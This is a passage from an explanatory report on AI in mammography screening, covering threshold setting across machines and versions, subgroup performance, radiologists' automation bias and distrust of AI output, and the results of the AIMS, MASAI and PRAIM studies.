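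Even with separate thresholds, the AI flagged 12.7% of women, about four times the 3.1% that the Swiss programme recalled. The high rate follows from choosing the thresholds with the Youden index, which weighs sensitivity and specificity equally, as does the AUC from a single yes-or-no point. With 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms, equal weighting means accepting up to about 173 extra false alarms to detect one more cancer, far more than the 18 to 33 implied by the Dutch readers' threshold. Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds on their test data, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new data.

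*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) reports more reassuring results. It simulated replacing one of two readers with AI, apparently the same product as in Aberdeen, on 275,900 mammograms. The results were at least noninferior to standard double reading for every manufacturer and site. At the site with IMS Giotto machines, recall fell from 9.2% to 7.8% and sensitivity from 88.8% to 87.5%. However, a human reader and arbitration can remove many of the AI's false alarms in such a simulation, so the combined result may stay steady while the AI's own recall rate varies.

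Updating the AI can also change its scores. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening exams, all taken on the same model of Siemens machine. For cancers found at screening or within the next two years, the AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The share of women with the top score of 10 rose slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

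A programme that flagged everyone with a score of 10 could have kept that threshold with the new version, and would have flagged 46 more cancers with about 600 more false alarms, or 13 per extra cancer. But this gain is an average, and the new version gave lower scores to 35 cancers that had scored 10 under the old one, including 11 that radiologists had found at screening. A programme that checked only the average would not notice that it had started to miss some cancers it used to flag.

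### Shifts that damage the ranking

A new threshold can fully correct a shift only if the order of the women's scores has stayed the same. Suppose that a model has an AUC of 0.90 on a binormal curve with *b* = 1, and that its threshold wrongly flags 5% of women without cancer. A machine upgrade might raise every score by half a standard deviation, or it might blur the images so that the AUC falls to 0.80:

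| | AUC | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 0.90 | 5% | 57% |
| Every score rises, old threshold | 0.90 | 13% | 75% |
| Every score rises, new threshold | 0.90 | 5% | 57% |
| Images blur, new threshold | 0.80 | 5% | 32% |

When every score rises equally, resetting the threshold restores the original performance. When the images blur, resetting it brings the false-positive rate back to 5%, but the model misses many more cancers. A clinic that checked only its recall rate would see almost no difference between the last two rows.

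The Philips machines in the Swiss study may have had both problems. Blum and colleagues consider the AI's performance on Philips images poor even with a separate threshold, because the AI flagged 27 of 35 cancers while double reading had found 33. They suspect that the developer trained it on too few Philips images. But the AI also flagged the smallest share of women at the Philips threshold, so part of the shortfall comes from where the researchers set that threshold. At the separate thresholds, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips, 86.8% on GE and 87.7% on Siemens. With only 35 cancers, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

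Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) report a clearer case of damaged ranking in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*. They trained several neural networks on scanned American film mammograms and tested four of them on images from China, India and Britain. Every AUC fell, by between 0.165 and 0.320. The network that did best on the American images dropped from 0.867 to 0.568 in China, 0.547 in India and 0.630 in Britain; random ranking would score 0.5. At 95% specificity, its sensitivity fell from 47% to between 11% and 14%, and changing the threshold could not make a model with such poor ranking useful.

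These falls are probably much larger than a clinic would see with a commercial product. The networks were trained on one small collection of film images, while the Chinese images came from digital machines. The three foreign collections also contained different kinds of cases, so some of the loss may be due to harder cases rather than to differences in the images or the women. Gabbualoy and colleagues cite a review of 89 studies of AI in radiology that found a median fall in AUC of only about 0.03 on outside data. They also describe a mammography model from New York whose AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76 on Australian women, then rose to 0.84 after further training on local images. Retraining can therefore restore a model's ability to rank cases, but the retrained model needs its own tests.

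### Keeping a threshold up to date

The safest start is a local test set of the clinic's own past mammograms with known outcomes, including some from every type of machine in use. With 1,000 recent mammograms, a clinic can estimate a 5% recall rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but estimating sensitivity takes many more. At nine cancers per 1,000 women, finding 100 cancers takes about 11,000 screens, and even then a sensitivity of 80% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

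Enriching a sample with cancers reduces the number of examinations needed to set a threshold. Schurz and colleagues took 867 cancer examinations and 4,334 healthy ones, and gave the healthy ones extra weight to restore their real share. The results were almost the same as those from about 40,900 examinations. This works only if the selected women are typical and the cancers and healthy cases come from the same mix of machines and years. When the researchers took healthy cases from 2008 to 2012 and cancers from 2015 to 2019, the threshold raised false positives by 87% to 130%.

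A clinic also needs to monitor the AI after it goes live. A tripling of the recall rate would stand out within days, but slow drift is harder to detect. If a service screens 400 women a week and the AI's true recall rate is 7%, chance alone will produce weekly rates from about 4.5% to 9.5%. Kelly and colleagues found that rates varied widely from week to week in London, and they consider eight weeks too short to judge how stable the system was.

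A rise in missed cancers takes far longer to detect. By a standard calculation, a service would need about 200 cancers before a change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The second 200 alone would require more screens than many services carry out in a year, and interval cancers can take up to three years to appear. De Vries and colleagues suggest considering a faster check, which is to image an artificial breast, or phantom, before and after each upgrade and see whether the AI's score changes. The check's value depends on how closely the phantom resembles real breasts.

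De Vries and colleagues avoided new shifts during their study by pausing all changes to the X-ray machines for a few months, but a clinic can't refuse upgrades for years. The vendor had recommended resetting the thresholds before the study began. The service lacked the time and couldn't complete the approval process, so it used the thresholds from the earlier Aberdeen study. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in that study. The rise may have been due to a machine update between the two studies, or to chance.

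Having several thresholds makes scores harder to interpret. In the Swiss programme, a score of 32 would count as suspicious on a GE machine and normal on a Siemens one. Radiologists usually read images from several machines in one session, and Blum and colleagues warn that a low Philips score might lead a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer. A programme could show radiologists the flag without the score, or buy the same machines for every site. If the AI ranks cases badly on one machine, the programme can stop using the AI on that machine.

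Many clinics would struggle to do all this alone, because smaller services see few cancers and the developer may control the threshold. A national programme could maintain a shared test set and check each new combination of AI version, machine model and machine software before any clinic used it. The number of combinations grows quickly, since two AI products, four machine models and two software versions for each machine already make 16.

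### How well one threshold serves different women

Even with the right overall recall rate, a single threshold can produce more missed cancers or false alarms in some groups of women than in others. All three AI systems in the Swedish study were significantly better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it among women over 70 than among women in their forties. They also did better on fatty breasts than on very dense ones. Radiologists also find dense breasts harder to read, so this doesn't show that AI would widen the gap. Checking that requires AI performance reported separately by breast density, which Ciurescu and colleagues found in only seven of 26 studies.

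A group can also affect the threshold even if it is too small to affect the AUC. When Schurz and colleagues left out women with the densest breasts, the AUC didn't change significantly, but a threshold set without them raised false positives in the whole population by 27% to 35%.

In AIMS, Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density and neighbourhood deprivation. They found no consistent pattern of harm. The AI tended to score Asian women and women in their fifties somewhat too high, though mostly at thresholds outside the range the study used.

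For two groups, the study couldn't show that the AI's sensitivity was within five percentage points of the first reader's. Among women in the lowest tenth of the deprivation index, the AI's sensitivity was seven points higher, but the uncertainty ranged from ten points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower, a difference of only one case because the group had so few cancers.

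A reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, which Kelly and colleagues equate to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. But at the rate in their own study, about 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women, it would require 20,000 to 26,000. Few services could reach that number for a minority group, and NHS records of ethnicity are often incomplete.

Derek Nguyen, a Duke University radiologist who has studied how patient characteristics affect AI, told Healthcare in Europe that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require companies to validate their products on diverse datasets. A clinic whose patients differ from those in a product's published tests may therefore have no evidence that the recall threshold suits them until it collects its own.

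## How radiologists perform when they see the AI's output

In many proposed uses of AI in screening, a radiologist sees the AI's output and then makes the decision. The AI's AUC is a poor guide to how accurate that radiologist will be. The AI improves detection only when it flags a cancer she would have missed and she accepts its advice. It can also cause her to miss a cancer if she drops a correct suspicion because the AI marked nothing.

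### How a better model can fail to help

Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers. She then reads the same mammograms with one of two models, which raise equal numbers of false alarms. When the model flags a cancer she had missed, she accepts the advice half the time. When it doesn't flag a cancer she had found, she reverses her finding a quarter of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
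|---|---|---|
| Cancers the model flags by itself | 80 | 84 |
| Flagged cancers that she had missed | 12 | 8 |
| Cancers she gains (half of those) | 6 | 4 |
| Unflagged cancers that she had found | 12 | 4 |
| Cancers she loses (a quarter of those) | 3 | 1 |
| Cancers she finds with the model | 83 | 83 |

Model B is the better classifier, but the radiologist finds no more cancers with it than with Model A, and one fewer than Model B finds alone. Its extra accuracy is mostly on cancers she already finds without help. If she accepted every correct flag and never dropped a cancer she had found herself, she would find 92 with Model A and 88 with Model B. Knowing that Model B is better could even lead her to miss more cancers. If she trusted it enough to drop half the cancers she had found but it had not flagged, she would find 82.

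People and AI seem to miss different cancers. Van Winkel and colleagues showed 14 radiologists 15 cancers that an AI had missed and 11 that human readers had missed. The cancers that people had missed were larger, with a median of 21 millimetres compared with 9. The radiologists also rated them "very visible" more often (26% of ratings compared with 17%), which suggests that some were oversights that a mark on the image could have prevented. The sample was small, and only the difference in size is statistically clear.

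The cancers lost when AI replaces a person can be serious. Kelly and colleagues classed 35 of the 40 lost in the AIMS simulation as high risk.

### The history of computer-aided detection

In the 1990s, Jiang and colleagues gave ten radiologists the output of a neural network that assessed whether clusters of calcifications were malignant. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.75, their sensitivity from 73.5% to 87.4% and their specificity from 31.6% to 41.9%, according to Ayer and colleagues. All ten radiologists agreed on 32% of the cases when they had the network's output, compared with 13% without it.

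Jiang's network judged calcifications that someone had already found. The computer-aided detection (CAD) software that American clinics bought a few years later marked suspicious places on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first CAD product in 1998, after promising results on test sets. Within three years, a tenth of American mammography facilities were using CAD.

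Researchers then looked at what happened in ordinary practice, using 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002:

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 screens | 14.7 | 17.6 |
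| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With computer-aided detection (CAD), radiologists recalled 31 more women per 1,000 screened and found almost no extra cancers. Specificity fell by more than chance would plausibly explain, but the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer.

Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it (P = 0.005), after adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. This suggests that CAD made radiologists worse at telling cancers from other findings, but the results from the seven facilities that adopted CAD don't clearly support that. Their sensitivity and specificity give an AUC of 0.936 before CAD and 0.934 with it, assuming the simplest binormal curve (*b* = 1). The radiologists there may simply have lowered their threshold for recall,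 which they could have done without CAD.

In a larger study published in 2015, Lehman and colleagues reported that radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with CAD and without it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that CAD failed partly because of how people evaluated it, introduced it and read mammograms with it.

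Today's systems are much more accurate than older CAD products. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites a British study in which one older product made 1.59 false marks per case. Google's current system made 0.12 per case among women without cancer. In a programme with eight cancers per 1,000 women, false marks per cancer would fall from about 200 to about 15. A radiologist who has to dismiss 200 false marks for each cancer may well stop paying attention to the marks.

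Results from practice are also better than they were for CAD, though they are a weaker test than randomised trials. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* that, in a study of more than 100,000 tomosynthesis examinations, radiologists using AI found more cancers without recalling more women. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), a page on DeepHealth's own website, describes a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. It reports that the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations when they used the company's AI workflow.

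CAD's poor results are therefore weak evidence that current AI won't help, but they are better evidence against relying on test sets, where CAD looked useful too.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion, even over one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

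| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave radiologists some protection against AI bias, but even the very experienced group was not fully protected. That group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

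These falls probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic. No radiologist read the cases without suggestions, so some of the errors might have happened anyway. A radiologist who chose category 5 instead of 4 was also marked wrong, although both lead to a biopsy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product.

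Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested real software in a later experiment, *Automation bias in action*. Ten NHS readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases six weeks later with Lunit's product. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

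The effect on ordinary screening would be smaller, because the AI had missed 14 of the test's 40 cancers. In the earlier comparison with 1,258 NHS readers, Lunit's software missed about 8% of the breasts with cancer. At that rate, a fall in sensitivity of 32 percentage points on the cases the AI missed would mean that readers missed two to three more cancers in every hundred. The AI would more than offset this if it raised readers' sensitivity by three percentage points on the other 92%.

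The readers' specificity also rose, from 21% to 39%, on 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. Automation bias would have lowered it. The readers may have been good at rejecting false marks, or they may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain part of the fall in sensitivity.

Eye-tracking data suggest a possible reason for the missed cancers. The readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers, who thought this reflected "reduced search effort". But the difference is less than one point over a 25-second reading, so it seems unlikely to explain most of the missed cancers. Where the readers looked may matter more than how often their gaze settled.

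When the AI is right, directing radiologists' attention to a few places can help them. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports an experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms. AI support led the radiologists to spend more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Sensitivity was 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

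Less experienced readers may gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings after seeing the AI's output. Their sensitivity for suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. However, the reference standard was expert opinion, so the trainees came closer to the experts' assessments but did not necessarily find more cancer.

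### Rejecting correct advice

Radiologists can also trust AI too little. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls this "algorithmic aversion". It warns that both biases may keep people and AI from correcting each other's errors as well as their separate results suggest.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in live screening at a Stockholm hospital, Lunit's software read the mammograms of about 55,000 women as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Radiologists then decided which of the flagged women to recall. According to DOTmed, they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. They recalled 38.6% of the women flagged by both the AI and one radiologist, and 57.2% of those flagged by two radiologists.

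Radiologists probably discounted the AI's flags too heavily. They recalled a low share of the women it flagged, even though DOTmed reports that the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's researchers thought radiologists agreed too readily with some of the AI's false flags and not readily enough with its correct ones.

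In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists treat AI and human opinions differently. Four radiologists reviewed the marks that a first reader had made on the mammograms of 220 women. The first reader was either an AI or a person, chosen at random, and the radiologists were told which it was in only half the cases.

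When the first reader was wrong, the radiologists' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the error came from the AI. Most of these corrected errors were false alarms. Telling the radiologists the first reader's identity raised the share of all errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. They also dismissed 13 correct marks by the AI.

This extra scrutiny didn't fully make up for the AI being a weaker first reader. The AI's specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. After the radiologists' review, 80.8% of decisions were correct when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a person had.

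### The AIMS arbitration study

The second part of AIMS is the largest test of how readers respond to an AI's output. In the first part, Google's system, working alone, had flagged more cancers than the first reader. Warren and colleagues then tested whether this advantage would remain after arbitration.

One study compared two ways of reading the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London services, with 39 months of follow-up. One used the original decisions of both human readers, and the other replaced the second reader with the AI. One service sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every proposed recall. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers judged the resulting 8,732 cases. For cases in which the AI had replaced the second reader, they saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's boxes around suspicious areas.

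| | Two people, before → after arbitration | First reader and AI, before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers flagged | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |
| Cancers found at screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the human-AI pair had flagged about 70 more of the 723 cancers than the two human readers had. After arbitration, the difference was about nine cancers, which could easily be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues had simulated the same replacement at five services without real arbitration panels, and estimated that cancer detection would rise by 18% to 20%. When panels made the decisions, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women.

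The AI workflow was noninferior in both sensitivity and specificity. The margin was again a generous five percentage points, but this made little difference because the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better, and specificity was at least as good. The clearest benefit was reduced labour. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 36% at one service and 44% at the other, even though arbitrations rose by 142% and 22% respectively. The estimate assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

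The panels overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged. For 13 of them, the NHS had found the cancer at the original screening. Another 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next round. Xi and Golden write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI in these cases, but it had often marked the wrong place. Of the 84 women for whom the researchers knew where the cancer was:

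| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places too | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only places without cancer | 36 |

When the box surrounded healthy tissue, a panel that saw healthy tissue had judged the image correctly, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere.

The panels also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false flags. They avoided about 25 false recalls for each of the 93 cancers, within the range of 18 to 33 implied by the Dutch radiologists' threshold. Counting only the 48 women with at least one correctly marked cancer, they avoided 48 false recalls for each. Accepting every flag would therefore not clearly have been better. To do better, the panels would have had to distinguish more of the true flags from the false ones, which was difficult because more than 90% of the cases they saw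 were women without cancer.

The panels also rejected cancers that human readers had flagged. Among the cancers that the NHS found only later, they rejected about 59% of those that the two human readers had flagged and 75% of those that the first reader and the AI had flagged. They also rejected 26 of the 352 cancers that the services had originally found. Some of the losses therefore occurred because these cancers are hard to see, not only because the panels distrusted the AI.

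Earlier mammograms may have made the panels more doubtful, because the readers could check them for changes and knew that the AI couldn't. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with 51% of all the women in the AI workflow's arbitrations. False marks may also have distracted the panels. The 93 women averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all the women with cancer.

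Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The readers learned to interpret its output from a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 respondents said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second lowest of five options, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications. More experience might improve their judgement of the AI, but it could also lead to automation bias.

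An AI system can be useful even when radiologists reject most of its flags. When the Aberdeen service used Mia as an extra check after double reading, senior readers recalled only 55 of the 1,345 women it flagged, and 11 of those 55 had cancer. De Vries and colleagues point out that this 20% cancer rate is close to the 21.9% for the service's routine recalls. The readers dismissed over half the flagged cases after looking at earlier mammograms. Longer follow-up would be needed to count any cancers among the 1,290 women they didn't recall.

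### Helping readers judge the advice

In the AIMS study, the readers saw the AI's boxes but not its scores, so they couldn't tell a high-scoring box from one that had barely passed the threshold. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value and the type of abnormality for each box, and later telling readers which women had cancer. Dratsch also suggested displaying confidence levels. These would help only if they were well calibrated.

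Another approach is to hide the AI's output until the radiologist has formed an opinion. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this in the laboratory. Participants who searched first and then saw the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the cancers the computer had correctly marked, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks from the start. Seeing the marks late makes it easier to disregard them, whether they are right or wrong, so the best order depends on how often the AI is right.

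Explaining the AI's score is a less certain remedy. Some systems do this with a heatmap of the areas that most influenced it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with advice and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category. According to the article's title, AI can "make the error more persuasive". Pesapane cautions that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why it matters, so a wrong answer can seem better supported than it is.

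At the RSNA conference that ended on December 3, 2026, Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a display that shows radiologists when to rely on the AI by sorting each case into one of three zones. A positive AI result is considered reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and a negative one in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists are advised to use their own judgement.

| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
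|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Share of cleared cases without cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

These figures come from Hall (2026), *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, whose summary gives the highest sensitivity as 93% instead of 95%. Specificity and AUC didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. The gain in sensitivity is large, but the test set was very unlike ordinary screening. One in three of the cases that the unaided radiologists cleared were cancers, compared with under 1% of cleared cases in the AIMS arbitration study.

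Bahl called for larger reader studies and tests on more diverse screening populations. Those studies should also report how many cases fall into each zone. If most of the difficult cases are "uncertain", radiologists will get the least help with them. Wrongly labeling a cancer "rule-out" could also make automation bias worse.

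## Prospective trials and decisions to adopt AI in screening

In most comparisons so far, researchers ran the AI on stored mammograms, so its output did not affect anyone's care. A prospective trial uses the AI in live screening and follows the women afterwards. MASAI, in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of this kind to report results. Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard double reading and needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The number of interval cancers was 12% lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

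### What a trial can measure

In live screening, a radiologist can recall a woman whom only the AI flagged, which removes much of the verification bias that affects retrospective studies. Live screening also shows how radiologists respond to the AI's output, including any automation bias and any correct flags they reject.

A study can do both of these things without random assignment, but randomisation is important for measuring missed cancers. These appear later as interval cancers, and their number depends on the women's age, breast density and family history as well as on how well their mammograms were read. Random assignment makes two large groups similar in their risk factors, including those nobody recorded. Any difference in interval cancers then comes from how the mammograms were read or from chance.

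A trial tests a whole workflow, including the AI, its thresholds, the rules for its use, and the radiologists. A good result therefore doesn't show which part was responsible, and may not hold if a clinic changes one of them.

### How MASAI worked

The trial recruited women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their X-rays, to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Only 172 women declined to take part, so the participants were close to an ordinary screening population. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

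The AI, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Its makers had set it up so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score.

| AI score | Expected share of mammograms | Radiologists who read it | AI marks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Yes |

Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of a reading. They were also told to recall any woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The extra cancers could therefore have come from the scores, the marks or this recall rule, and the trial can't separate their effects.

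Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results. The software failed on 342 mammograms in the AI group, so those women had standard reading instead. The researchers still counted those women in the AI group, because a clinic that adopts the software will have failures too.

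### More cancers from fewer readings

After 19 exclusions, the results were:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
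| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increase in detection is unlikely to be due to chance alone (P = 0.002), but its size is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%.

In MASAI, radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, with only seven more false alarms. If the Dutch radiologists who rated mammograms on a tablet had recalled more women, they would have had about 33 to 35 false alarms for each extra cancer found. MASAI's radiologists must therefore have become better at telling cancers from other findings, not just more willing to recall women.

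The 44.2% cut in workload is a reduction in the number of readings. The saving in time could be smaller if radiologists take longer over a mammogram when they know nobody else will read it.

### Whether "12% fewer" interval cancers is a real difference

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI support made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute decrease of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

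The 12% reduction was not statistically distinguishable from no difference. The trial still showed noninferiority, because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase and the researchers had set a margin of 20% in advance. It would not have shown noninferiority with a margin of 15%.

Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the investigators' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". At Swedish rates, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in interval cancers. Live Science was less careful in *'A second set of eyes'*, reporting that AI-supported screening had reduced interval cancers and calling the trial the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients.

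The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, with 75 invasive cancers compared with 89, and 38 large cancers compared with 48. The largest relative difference, 43 compared with 59, was in subtypes other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. A simple test on the last pair gives P of about 0.11, so even that difference may be due to chance.

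The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031), although the result for interval cancers was unclear. The two can differ because sensitivity also depends on how many cancers screening finds. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355). If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, a rise of 4.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and sensitivity would have risen by those 4.6 points even if all 76 extra cancers had been harmless.

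### Overdiagnosis

Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. AI support probably found cancers that would otherwise have stayed undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may have saved some women from a more advanced cancer, but other women may have been overdiagnosed.

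Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false positive because the biopsy correctly shows cancer, but treatment can only harm the woman. Doctors can't tell which women are overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate the number by comparing groups. In *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report estimates from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

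The types of cancer found in MASAI are fairly reassuring about overdiagnosis. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which are confined to where they began and may never spread. About half of these were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. The AI group also had 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. Of these, 21 were subtypes other than luminal A. But a small, slow-growing invasive cancer can also be overdiagnosed, especially in an older woman.

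If the AI led to earlier diagnoses, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group. That result wouldn't rule out overdiagnosis, because standard screening could find the same harmless cancers in the control group two years later. Comparing the groups would at least show whether AI-supported screening finds cancers that ordinary screening never would. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team plans to study the next round, the long-term rate of advanced cancers, and costs.

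### Prospective studies without random assignment

Other prospective studies also found at least as many cancers with AI, though they used it in different ways:

| Study | How the researchers made the comparison | What the AI did | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Random assignment | Chose one or two readers and marked findings | +29% (9% to 51%) |
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose whether to use AI | Tagged normal cases and warned about suspicious ones | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
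| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Different combinations of readers on the same women | Replaced one of two radiologists | +4% (0% to 9%) |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Readings with and without AI | Supported a single radiologist | +13.8% |

PRAIM is the largest of these studies, with 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites. Radiologists could open each mammogram in their usual viewer or in one with AI (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). A woman counted in the AI group if either of her two readers used the AI viewer. The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal". Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they were about to clear a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious.

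This design makes the comparison depend on statistical adjustment. The AI had tagged 59.4% of mammograms as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group, so radiologists tended to use the AI viewer on easier cases. The researchers weighted the women's data to balance the groups by the AI's rating and by the pair of radiologists who read the images.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
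|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

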